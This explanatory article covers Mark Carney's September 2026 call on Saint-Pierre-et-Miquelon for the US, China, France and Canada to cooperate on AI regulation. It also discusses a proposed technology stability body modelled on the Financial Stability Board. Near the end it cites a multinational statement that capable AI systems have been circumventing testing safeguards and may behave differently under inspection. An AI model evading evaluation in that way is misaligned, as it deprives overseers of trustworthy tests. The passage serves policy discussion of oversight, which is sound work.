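# Carney's call at Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon for the United States, China, France and Canada to cooperate on AI

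## Why did Carney and Macron meet on a French archipelago off Newfoundland?

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met France's president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a group of small French islands just off Canada's Atlantic coast. Most of the agenda was trade, defence and energy, but Carney also proposed that France, Canada, the United States and China work together on artificial intelligence (AI), as The New Indian Express reported in *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (2026). Carney said these four countries were at the forefront of the field and should cooperate so that AI is properly regulated and "safe and effective".

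Carney has been Canada's prime minister since March 2025. He is a former central banker who once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Macron has been France's president since 2017, and his second and final term ends in May 2027. The two knew each other well by then. The Canadian Press counted a meeting in Paris that June as at least their seventh one-on-one discussion since Carney took office (*Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France*, CFJC Today, 2026).

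### The islands

Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon lies off the south coast of Newfoundland, the large island in Canada's far east. *Prime Minister Carney to visit Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon to strengthen ties with France* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the release that announced the trip on 13 September, gives the distance as about 25 kilometres, while *Carney heading to Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon for meeting with Macron* (Morrison, 2026) gives it as about 20. Some 5,800 people live there. The archipelago is a French overseas collectivity, so it belongs to France but runs many local affairs through its own elected council. France once controlled vast territories in what are now Canada and the United States, and these islands are its last possession in North America. They give Canada and France a shared maritime border.

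Carney was the first Canadian prime minister to make an official visit to the islands, according to *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's short published account of the meeting. The news agency AFP called him the first to visit at all. Ottawa's claim is safer because it covers only official visits.

The location was partly a matter of convenience. Macron had planned to spend three days on the islands before flying to New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Carney, who was due in New York on the Monday, chose to join him. Morrison called the meeting "mostly symbolic" and reported that both governments described it as a demonstration of unity and respect.

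Carney and Macron also had business to discuss. Ottawa's announcement listed aerospace, energy, critical minerals, quantum technology, satellites and supercomputing, and in his statement there, Carney put AI first among the areas where the two countries were deepening their work. Macron wanted Canadian liquefied natural gas for Europe's Atlantic ports because the war in Iran was disrupting energy markets, according to the Associated Press report *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (ABC News, 2026).

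After lunch the leaders attended a ceremony for the volunteers of Free France, the movement that kept fighting Nazi Germany after France surrendered in 1940. The islands joined the movement in 1941. According to the readout, Carney and Macron also reaffirmed the sovereignty of Canada and of the archipelago, which allies do not normally need to do for each other but had a reason to do in September 2026.

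### Trump's map and the trade war

US President Donald Trump had repeatedly spoken of making Canada the 51st American state. On Monday 7 September, thirteen days before the meeting, he posted a map on his social network, Truth Social, without explanation. It showed the American flag covering the United States, Canada, Greenland, Iceland, Mexico and the Caribbean, all labelled "United States of America", according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Trump sparks fury with post of map with Canada, Iceland* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the image as apparently AI-generated in *Trump shares map depicting expanded U.S. territory* (2026).

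Trump first published the map in a post on 7 September. *Trump posts map appearing to show North America, other territories* (2026), a report by Turkey's Anadolu agency carried by The Express Tribune the same day, is among the earliest press accounts. AFP's story of 20 September from Saint-Pierre dates the post to "Monday", which a reader would take to mean 14 September, a week too late. But it adds that the American flag on the map also covered several French territories, including Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, where Macron and Carney met. AFP's and Xinhua's accounts of 8 September do not mention the French territories.

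The map had no caption, and how seriously to take it is debatable. AFP counted around 100 messages from Trump over that holiday weekend. One was a cartoon in which he stood over Carney in an ice hockey match and told him "Get up governor", using the title for the head of an American state. In another he laid claim to the Moon. Alongside those messages, the map looks like mockery.

The Nordic governments took the map seriously. Iceland summoned the American ambassador. Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, saw the map as a sign that Trump still had "some kind of maximalist vision", according to ABC News' *Trump's map-making on social media stirs controversy in North Atlantic* (2026). Trump had threatened for months to seize Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Shortly before the Saint-Pierre meeting, he announced a deal that left the island under Danish control but expanded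 the American military presence there. Macron welcomed the deal for easing tensions on the Saturday, the day before Carney landed. Canadians could see that Trump's threat had still led to a change in Greenland, even though he never carried it out.

The United States and Canada were also in a trade war. Talks collapsed in August, and the Trump administration then enforced 50% tariffs on dozens of Canadian products, from hockey sticks to wine, as ABC News reported in *EU offers Canada 'associate membership' amid US trade war* (2026). Each side blamed the other for the breakdown. Canada answered with dollar-for-dollar tariffs, which took effect on 8 September, the day after the map. Trump had also signed an order in August to rename Lake Ontario, which the two countries share, "Lake America", but the order has no force in Canada. The tariffs hurt far more than the order because roughly 70% of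 Canadian exports go to the United States.

Ottawa announced Carney's trip to the islands six days after Trump's post, so the map may have prompted it. But neither the announcement nor the readout mentions Trump, and Macron was going to be there anyway. The two leaders' public remarks are better evidence of what they wanted from the setting. On his arrival Macron reaffirmed that the territory was French and dismissed "strange ideas" to the contrary. At the joint news conference he described Canada and France as "two great, independent nations who want to remain so".

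### Canada's turn to Europe

Carney came to Saint-Pierre after a week of European diplomacy. On 16 September, four days earlier, he attended Ursula von der Leyen's annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, told him she would like to work with him on "opening the door for Canada being the first associate member of the EU".

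Headlines called this an offer of associate membership, which slightly overstated it. EU law has no such status, and von der Leyen did not define one. She described an "Alliance for the Future" that would build on the existing free trade agreement between Canada and the EU and cover areas including defence production, energy, critical minerals, cybersecurity, quantum computing and AI, according to ABC News' *EU chief Ursula von der Leyen says she wants Canada to become* (2026). Nobody could say who would have to approve the new status. Every step towards ordinary membership needs the consent of all 27 member states, and von der Leyen was speaking only for the Commission.

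On the Sunday before the speech, Carney told reporters in Toronto that Canada was not seeking to join the EU but wanted a "unique alliance" with it. A Canadian official had told the Associated Press that Ottawa was exploring ties that could stop just short of membership, and that it would seek the right for Canadians to live and work in Europe without visas.

The EU was offering Canada another place to sell and invest, but it was not taking Canada's side against Washington. Von der Leyen presented the partnership as directed against no one, and the EU had made its own trade agreement with Trump that capped American tariffs at 15% on the vast majority of EU exports. Canada had refused American terms that Carney thought would weaken its sovereignty.

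The proposal soon met resistance. By 29 October, Canadian and EU officials had replaced the words "associate member" with "ever closer association" in the declaration for their coming summit, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *Canada, EU officials Drop 'Associate Member' From Joint Summit Declaration* (2026). The next day, in Montréal, leaders launched the Alliance for the Future through Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026). Carney nonetheless set June 2027 as his deadline for associate membership, which Germany has fiercely opposed, according to Euronews' *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027* (2026). On 20 September, when the idea was four days old, Carney could still speak of it as a success.

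Carney and Macron announced a General Security of InformationAgreement between Canada and France in Paris on 12 June 2026. Such agreements set rules for how each government protects the other's secrets, so that officials and approved companies in both countries can share them. According to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), this one will make it easier to exchange classified information on defence, space, aerospace, cybersecurity, maritime systems and AI, and will give Canadian firms better access to French defence contracts.

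The agreement was not yet in force when the leaders announced it, and its main purposes are military and industrial. They announced no commitment in it on how either country should regulate AI. Still, with it Canada and France had begun to treat AI as a matter of shared security three months before Carney's appeal.

France could offer Canada political weight, an AI industry of its own and a seat alongside Canada and the United States in the G7 group of large advanced economies. These were useful to Carney, who wanted middle powers, the states ranking below the United States and China, to act together. France could not replace the American market, because Canada sold it only $5 billion worth of goods in 2025, and it is only Canada's third-largest export market within the EU.

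### Frontier models, and why governments were arguing about them

AI probably produced Trump's map, but image generators were not what worried governments most that September. The argument was about frontier models.

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Its developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the results are useful. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering questions about a medical scan. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. The companies that build frontier models are called frontier labs.

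Most of these companies keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, private and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, which makes it cheap to use and easy to adapt. But the developer cannot withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

Frontier models are hard to regulate because developers don't program each ability into them. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it, and tests don't catch everything. Many of the abilities also have harmful uses. A model that is good at finding software flaws will help engineers fix them and help intruders break in. And because people in one country can use a model trained in another, no government can manage the risk entirely through its own laws.

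Von der Leyen took this up in the same speech in which she made her proposal to Carney. She called herself an optimist about AI but argued that Europe would never unlock its possibilities without addressing its risks. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes plans for a meeting with the main frontier labs on how Europe could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", or manage how fast more powerful models arrive. The Commission also intends to keep working with "like-minded partners" on model testing, verification and early warning.

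Even close allies disagreed on how far to go, and Carney had remarked on the G7 governments' range of approaches to AI before their summit at Évian in June. That month, his own government introduced a narrower bill on consumer chatbots. It would require the companies behind them to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have procedures ready for users in crisis over self-harm, suicide or violence. A national law can apply to a company that serves Canadian customers, but it has much less influence over how fast laboratories in California or China build the next frontier model. For that, Carney needed Washington and Beijing, neither of which was an obvious like-minded partner that month.

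## What did Carney say about AI on 20 September 2026?

Carney named the United States and China when he and Macron spoke to the press, but reporters recorded only a few sentences of his appeal for the two countries to cooperate with France and Canada on AI. The leaders spent most of the day on other business, and the Canadian government's own account did not mention the United States, China or regulation.

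### The day on the islands

Macron landed late on Saturday and went first to the village of Miquelon, where residents are starting to move their homes a kilometre and a half away from the rising sea. He promised them he would speed up the project, according to *Macron et Carney défendent un rapprochement profond* (2026), a report by the Swiss news agency ATS on the site of the regional broadcaster La Télé.

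Carney's plane was due at 12:30 p.m. on Sunday. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Sunday, September 20, 2026* (2026), the schedule his office sent to the media the evening before, lists a working lunch with Macron at 12:45 p.m., closed to the press. Macron was waiting when Carney stepped off the plane, and The New Indian Express described a warm handshake and a long embrace. Both men posted video of the greeting on X, Macron with the line "In a world in crisis, our friendship is a strength" and Carney with a short message in English and French.

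The order of events after that is less clear. The readout puts the Free France ceremony after the talks but doesn't cover the statements to the press. ATS reports that Carney spoke after he and Macron bowed before the monument to the volunteers, so the most likely order is lunch, the monument, then the press. La Télé's page is timed at 17:50 in Switzerland, which was 13:50 on the islands, only about an hour after lunch was due to start. That is early for this order, so either the programme moved quickly or ATS later updated its story without changing the timestamp.

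ATS recalled that the islands had rallied to Free France at General Charles de Gaulle's initiative, against the wishes of US President Franklin D. Roosevelt. Roosevelt wanted to preserve the status quo with Vichy, the French regime that collaborated with Nazi Germany. At the ceremony, Carney said that history remembers those who defend their sovereignty. Neither leader mentioned Trump by name, according to ATS.

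### What the two leaders agreed

The press previews of the meeting did not list AI. *Carney to meet with Macron in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon next week* (Passafiume, 2026) repeated the topics from the Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, which had energy and defence in its title. *Rencontre Carney-Macron à Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon* (L'Écho de Laval, 2026), published on the morning of the visit, named only aerospace, energy and critical minerals.

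The readout from the Prime Minister of Canada gives these results:

| Subject | What the leaders did | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Ordered work on shared infrastructure, such as launch systems and ground stations | Space agencies, defence ministries and industry |
| Business | Welcomed a new partnership between the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and its French counterpart, CCI France | The two chambers |
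| Defence, aerospace and wildfires | Agreed to deepen collaboration | Unstated |
| Energy security | Agreed to strengthen cooperation | Unstated |
| Ties between the archipelago and Atlantic Canada | Asked for more work on trade, the energy transition, climate resilience and cross-border security | The Regional Joint Cooperation Commission, an existing body |
| AI | Emphasised that leading AI nations must collaborate | Unstated |

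The leaders were most concrete about space, where they gave particular agencies tasks. The archipelago could benefit from this work because it has several projects for satellite ground stations. The leaders also gave the regional commission definite instructions. On AI, they assigned no tasks and said only what they thought a group of countries should do, though most of those countries were not at the meeting.

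The leaders also talked about Ukraine, European and transatlantic security, the Middle East, the Arctic and Canada's planned alliance with the European Union. The readout has two sentences on AI, in the eighth of its eleven paragraphs. Some headlines gave AI more prominence. The News International's *Canada and France deepen ties on defence, AI, space and critical minerals* (2026) lists AI second in its title, but the agreements it describes concern space, regional cooperation and the chambers of commerce.

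### The text of the AI remarks

AFP quoted Carney in a Portuguese-language report, which a Brazilian newspaper published that afternoon as Estado de Minas' *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026). In English, Carney's sentence begins "We need to join forces to ensure proper regulation" and then mentions the need to ensure that AI is "safe and effective". AFP names the four countries in its own words, quoting only the phrase "na vanguarda da IA" ("at the forefront of AI"). AFP's longer English story in The New Indian Express covers the whole visit and reports in one sentence, without quoting Carney, that he proposed that the four countries work together on AI.

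Nine days later, the Chinese service of Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, published a longer version in *加拿大跻身“AI前沿四国”？* (2026). In it, Carney first says that Canada and France both recognise how deeply AI affects their people. He then says that only four countries are at the forefront of AI, which he lists as France, Canada, China and the United States, and that they need to work together on the right framework to make AI safe and effective.

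Sputnik's version needs some caution because it has Carney listing fishing, security and energy as areas for closer cooperation between Canada and France, while AFP and ATS both attribute that list to Macron. Carney may have repeated it, or Sputnik may have mixed up the speakers. Sputnik's use of "only" also makes the claim stronger than in AFP's report, since calling four countries leaders doesn't rule out a fifth.

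"Safe and effective" may be Carney's own phrase or a translation from French, because none of these reports identifies the language he was speaking. One passage of his remarks was reported in both languages. The News International quoted his prepared text in English, including the hope that Canadians and Europeans could "live our lives as we choose", and ATS gave the same thought in French as "vivre comme nous l'entendons". AFP's "segura e eficaz" matches the English words, but it could be a translation from either language.

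Macron's remarks offer a rough check on the accuracy of AFP's Portuguese version. ATS quotes his line about two great independent nations in French, and the Portuguese follows it almost word for word. "Nous croyons ensemble" ("we believe together") becomes "Acreditamos juntos", whereas AFP's English version has the freer "We both believe". If AFP translated Carney's sentence in the same way, the Portuguese is probably a good guide to his meaning. Sputnik's Chinese version also has "safe and effective", though Sputnik may have taken the phrase from AFP.

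Two of the words are still hard to pin down:

- **Regulation.** AFP has "regulamentação adequada", proper regulation, where Sputnik has "the right framework". Regulation usually means rules that companies must obey, while a framework can be voluntary. If Carney spoke French, he may have used *encadrement*, which could produce either translation, but that is a guess.
- **Safe.** The Portuguese "segura" can mean safe or secure, and so can the Chinese word in Sputnik's version. People who work on AI often separate the two. Safety is mostly about an AI system causing harm, including by accident, and security is mostly about attackers who steal a model, tamper with it or misuse it. Carney could have meant both.

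Elsewhere in his remarks, Carney said that sovereignty now goes beyond a country's ability to feed, fuel and defend itself and also requires "secure access to AI", according to the prepared text quoted by The News International. AI came first in a list that also included semiconductors, critical minerals, payment systems, clean energy technologies, vaccines and space-based communications.

Secure access was a different concern from the one behind his four-country appeal, which was about rules for the technology itself. A country that depends on foreign models has a problem if a foreign company or government cuts it off, and Canada was in a trade war with the United States, where many of the leading models come from. A government can reasonably want both secure access and rules, but it might pursue secure access by relying less on the United States, whose cooperation it needs on the rules.

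### What Macron said

AFP and ATS quoted Macron on several subjects that day, but not on AI. He said France and Canada share a belief in democracy, the rule of law, international law, free and fair trade, strategic autonomy and decisions based on science. He promised a "deep rapprochement" on fishing, security and energy, and thanked Carney for responding quickly to his request for concrete energy projects.

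The French-language report from the Swiss news agency ATS did not mention Carney's AI remarks either, though it covered the leaders' statements in some detail. The most closely related passage described the islanders' hopes for an undersea cable between Brittany and New York, which could bring them data-processing work.

The evidence that Macron agreed with Carney comes from Ottawa's readout, according to which the two leaders together emphasised that leading AI nations must collaborate. Macron probably did agree with something that general, especially as he had hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June, where the leaders discussed AI. But that statement doesn't commit him to a group of four or show that he wanted China in it.

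In his speech at the United Nations later that month, Macron called for AI infrastructure independent of the United States and China, according to Sputnik, and hoped to pursue cooperation on AI through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. This is compatible with Carney's appeal, since a country can build its own data centres and still want common rules. But it suggests that Macron was at least as concerned with Europe's dependence on the two larger powers as with cooperating with them.

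### How the Canadian readout differs

The readout has two sentences on AI. In the first, Carney and Macron build on the discussions at Évian and stress that leading AI nations, "of which Canada and France are two", must collaborate. In the second, Carney emphasises Canada's role as a reliable partner in developing emerging technologies responsibly.

The readout and AFP's report both include the idea that the leading countries should work together. Ottawa did not name the other leading countries or mention regulation. Its closest phrase to "safe and effective" is "responsible development", which is vaguer because companies as well as governments can promise it.

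The readout refers to the G7 summit in Évian, and China does not belong to the G7, so someone who read only the readout would probably imagine cooperation among allies, perhaps with a few others invited. AFP reported that Carney wanted the Chinese government involved from the start.

The readout may omit the four countries simply because it is mainly an account of a meeting. Carney named them in front of the press and may never have put the idea to Macron in those terms over lunch. But Ottawa did include the ceremony, which was a public event, and its officials could have added a line about the proposal. They may instead have preferred not to put the names in writing. Washington was imposing tariffs on Canada, and a formal text that set China beside the United States as a partner could have caused trouble. It would also have attached Macron's name to a proposal that Carney may have made alone.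 The readout doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

### What the remarks left open

Carney did not name a forum for this cooperation, though all four countries belong to the G20 and the United Nations, where he could raise it. He gave no date for a first meeting, offered no draft text, and did not tell reporters that he had spoken to Trump or to China's president, Xi Jinping, about the idea.

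He did not define "safe" either. The phrase "safe and effective" is familiar from medicine, where a company generally has to show a regulator that a drug meets both standards before selling it. A similar system for frontier models would be very demanding, because governments would have to approve each release. Carney may instead have been asking for tests by the developers themselves, for shared technical standards, or simply for governments to pay attention.

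It is also unclear what he wanted to regulate. His government's June chatbot bill dealt with consumer products. An agreement with the United States and China might instead concern the training of frontier models or their use in cyberattacks or by armed forces, and these would involve different officials and very different negotiations.

Carney was making at least a general appeal, because every version has him calling for the leading countries to work together. AFP's wording also supports a more specific reading, in which each government regulates the companies under its own jurisdiction and the four coordinate their rules to avoid conflicts and gaps. Such an arrangement would not require a treaty. The phrase "proper regulation" fits this reading well, and Sputnik's "right framework" also fits.

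Reading Carney's remarks as a proposal for a four-country pact is weaker, because he offered no terms. He did list four governments and want them to join forces, and AFP's English story describes this as a proposal. But the list may only have been his answer to the question of who mattered most in AI. Even in Sputnik's version, "only" describes which countries lead, and Carney doesn't say that others should stay out.

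Carney did not ask for a pause in AI development or a ban on any kind of model, and he did not offer Canada as a mediator between the United States and China. None of the reports of his remarks on the islands mention the technology stability body, the global institution for overseeing AI that he also called for that September.

Li Ruiju, a professor at a university in Xi'an interviewed by Sputnik, thought the remark was mainly about status. She argued that by placing Canada and France beside the two AI superpowers, Carney flattered an ally and linked the two countries as middle powers that could win more influence over AI rules together. She also thought he was speaking to Canadian voters, who would like to hear that their country was a technological leader. Her account explains why he might have chosen these countries and this setting, and why he did not need to give details. But it is an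 interpretation of his motives, and he could have wanted both a higher standing for Canada and the cooperation itself.

Carney and Macron agreed to continue their discussions in New York over the following days, during the UN General Assembly.

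## What kind of international cooperation on AI was Carney proposing?

Carney most likely wanted governments to agree on common standards for AI and then enforce them at home, as they already do for banks. He gave no design for this on Saint-Pierre, but in September 2026 he also said that a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he once chaired, would make sense. Earlier in the year he had talked about AI mainly as a problem of dependence, and he wanted Canada and similar countries to respond by building more of their own AI.

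### From Davos to Évian

On 20 January, Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together instead of bargaining one by one with much stronger countries. He complained, in Newsday's (2026) later summary, that hegemons like the United States had used economic integration to bully smaller countries. He mentioned AI only briefly, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between the hegemons and the giant cloud companies. Eight days after the speech, McCoubrey (2026), in *Gen AI needs a Carney Moment*, asked for the same honesty about generative AI.

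Carney's September appeal to China and the United States was a change of direction, because China is not a like-minded democracy and he had presented the United States as a large part of the problem. It was not necessarily a contradiction, since a country can build AI with its friends and still want its rivals to accept the same safety rules. At Davos, Carney had also argued for different coalitions on different issues.

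On 4 June, Carney launched a national AI strategy called AI for All. Slow adoption of AI could leave "critical parts of our AI ecosystem under foreign control", according to the announcement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). At the launch in Toronto, Carney also warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians.

The US government gave him an example within days. It ordered Anthropic, a leading American frontier lab, to deny all non-Americans access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and officials cited an unspecified national security concern, according to The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer, including Americans. Press reports called this an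 export ban, and American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

Carney responded on Sunday 14 June, during a visit to Ireland on his way to the G7 summit. He blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and did not criticise Washington. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Platt and Seal, 2026, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*). He wanted to "build out and diversify" in response. In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and he made a similar point on Saint-Pierre three months later.

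He also compared the episode to the financial crisis of 2008, when banks had lent to one another so heavily that trouble at one threatened the rest. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* connects this to his warning about "model risk". Bankers normally use that term for losses from trusting a faulty mathematical model. But customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because a government intervened, and neither model was known to be faulty. International safety rules wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. More suppliers would at least have reduced the disruption, so the remedy Carney proposed in June suited the problem he described.

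The G7 summit in Évian held a session on AI on 17 June, its last day. The leaders invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to a working lunch, along with the heads of smaller labs such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. The theme of the lunch was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea were among the guest countries at the summit.

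That title may explain the phrase Carney used in September. "Safe and effective" is the lunch's theme without "rapid", and according to the Canadian readout from Saint-Pierre, he and Macron were building on the Évian discussions. If he was echoing the lunch, the phrase is diplomatic shorthand, and he probably did not mean that AI should need anything like drug approval. This is an inference from the wording, and the readout does not report what the leaders concluded over lunch.

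### The technology stability body

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of some of the biggest AI companies called for action. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) described a heated global debate, after a period when Canada and several other countries had focused on AI's economic benefits.

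Carney made his suggestion while this was happening. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported on Tuesday 22 September that he had said "last week" that a body like the FSB would make sense. The agency quoted only the words "technology stability" and did not report which day he spoke, where or to whom.

Carney probably said this before he went to Saint-Pierre. "Last week", written on a Tuesday, normally means the previous working week, here 14 to 18 September, although it might stretch to include Sunday the 20th. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on Friday 18 September and later said he had met his counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about the board, which also suggests the earlier date. So Carney may well have had the board in mind when he named the four countries,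 but there is no report of him connecting the two.

Carney said that an institution would make sense, which is less than proposing one. The Canadian Press reported nothing from him about who would join the body, who would pay for it or what it could require of anyone.

Solomon was more specific, calling it a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. He said he had raised it with the G7 on 22 September. Third-party evaluation of this kind, meaning tests by an organisation independent of the developer, would go well beyond the role of the FSB, which does not inspect banks or approve their products. Solomon may have wanted a stronger institution than the FSB, which Carney had used as a comparison, or he may have been describing tests that national agencies would run to a common standard.

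Carney also endorsed a joint statement on frontier models that day, which Canada and 19 other countries issued at the UN General Assembly, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The signatories, who included Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, suggested an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. This is the fullest description of such an institution that Carney endorsed in September. But the governments only said that UN members should "explore" it, and Trump rejected any global control of AI the same day.

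When asked on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leading role, Solomon suggested that it was not, saying Canada was "advocating alongside our partners". A week earlier, though, he had announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI.

The body still did not exist in December. In November, Carney had called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk", according to the headline of Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

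### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 established the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to strengthen regulation after the global financial crisis and to watch for new risks, according to CNN (2026). *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Financial Stability Board, 2026) lists its members as national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, groups of regulators and committees of central bank experts. The national seats belong to finance ministries, central banks and market regulators. The United States, China, France and Canada all have seats, so the four countries Carney named already belong to the organisation he wanted to copy.

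Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada when he succeeded Mario Draghi as chair of the FSB in November 2011, and he kept the post after he moved to the Bank of England in 2013. WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* covered the start of his second three-year term, which was later extended to 2018. Canada still has an important role at the FSB, where Tiff Macklem, the current governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the main committee for monitoring risks.

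The FSB's work usually begins when G20 leaders or finance ministers ask it to study a problem or propose a remedy and report back by a certain date. The chair also writes to the ministers before their meetings. Andrew Bailey, the current chair and governor of the Bank of England, did so in August 2026 before a meeting in North Carolina and again before one in Bangkok (Bailey 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

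Specialist committees write most of the detailed standards. The Basel Committee covers banking, and other committees cover insurance and securities markets. The FSB coordinates their work, fills gaps that span more than one sector, and issues some standards itself. It makes decisions by consensus in its plenary, where all its members meet.

None of this is legally binding. The FSB cannot fine a bank or sue a government, and a standard takes effect only when national authorities put it into their own rules. The FSB relies on peer review, in which members agree to let experts from other members examine how far they have carried out agreed reforms. The reviewers write a report, the members discuss it and the FSB publishes it. A finance ministry that has fallen behind has to explain itself to colleagues whose cooperation it needs, and investors can read the report. The agenda for the plenary's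 meeting in London on 1 June 2026 included the monitoring of implementation and good practice for banks that adopt AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

Peer pressure has limits. The Basel Committee runs similar reviews, and in 2014 it graded the European Union's bank capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the agreed standard, partly because of their lighter treatment of loans to small businesses. The EU kept that treatment. The United States missed the committee's January 2023 deadline for its last major package of capital rules, and neither it nor the EU faced a formal penalty.

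### An example: extra capital for the largest banks

The FSB is best known for its list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. In 2008, governments found they could not let most such banks collapse, so taxpayers bore risks that shareholders had profited from. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB to propose remedies by October 2010, including extra capital requirements.

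Capital here means, roughly, money from shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee worked out how to decide which banks needed more. It scores each one on size, connections to other financial firms, cross-border business, complexity and how hard it would be to replace. Each category counts for a fifth. The score is approximately the bank's share of the world total, in hundredths of a percentage point, so an average share of 4.5% gives a score of 450. Under the current method, the score determines the extra capital:

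| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with safer ones counted at less than their full value. Every large bank must have capital worth 4.5% of these assets plus a general buffer of 2.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of them, that comes to $70 billion. If the bank has a score of 450, it must have another 2.5%, or $25 billion, for a total of $95 billion. If it shrinks or simplifies its business enough to score below 430, it needs $5 billion less capital. The rule therefore gives banks a reason to become less dangerous as well as protection if they fail.

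The FSB published its first list of 29 banks in November 2011, on the day Carney became chair. Eight were American and one, Bank of China, was Chinese. National regulators then had to adopt their own rules. The US Federal Reserve did so in July 2015 and estimated that its eight banks would need between 1% and 4.5% in extra capital. The top of that range was above the international scale. Governments phased in the requirements between 2016 and 2019, about a decade after the Pittsburgh summit.

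### How well the model fits AI

Bailey has made much of the case for treating AI in a similar way, though he did not call for a new institution. In his 28 August letter to G20 finance ministers, he wrote that "AI will not respect national borders". He argued that differences in countries' laws, defences against hackers and ability to recover from an attack could harm people far from where an incident starts. Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, quotes him as saying that safe model release and deployment "on a global basis" should be a priority.

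The FSB was created to deal with cross-border risk. Bailey also saw a danger in how much of the financial system relies on a small number of outside companies, because a single attack could undermine confidence everywhere. He was writing about banks' technology suppliers in general, but the point applies to frontier labs too. Carney had made a related argument in June, when he compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks in 2008. If only a handful of companies build the most dangerous systems, governments have fewer companies to supervise, and a common standard means each company doesn't have to satisfy dozens of different ones.

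Bailey's intervention carries some weight because the FSB does not normally deal with how a technology company releases its products. His previous two letters focused on matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that the FSB had also been gathering members' information about Anthropic's Mythos since April, to help regulators and central bankers judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. Sharing information in this way needs no treaty or agreed score, so a technology stability body could probably start there. But Bailey was concerned with financial stability, and the FSB said it would look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", which does not extend to most of the harm AI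 might cause outside finance.

The difficulties below are inferences from how bank regulation works, not objections drawn from critics of Carney's idea. First, AI has no equivalent of bank capital. Accountants can disagree about the value of a loan, but a regulator who demands another $25 billion of capital can check whether the bank has it. Nobody can yet say that one model is 2.5% riskier than another, or how much of a particular safeguard would make up for the difference. The EU's AI law uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a first indication of serious risk. That amount can be measured, but it only loosely predicts what the model can do.

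Testing the finished model is a better guide, but the signatories of the 20-country statement acknowledged that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards". Bankers have hidden losses from their supervisors, but the loans themselves do not behave differently during an inspection. A body that relied on tests before release would need much better tests and would have to keep changing them.

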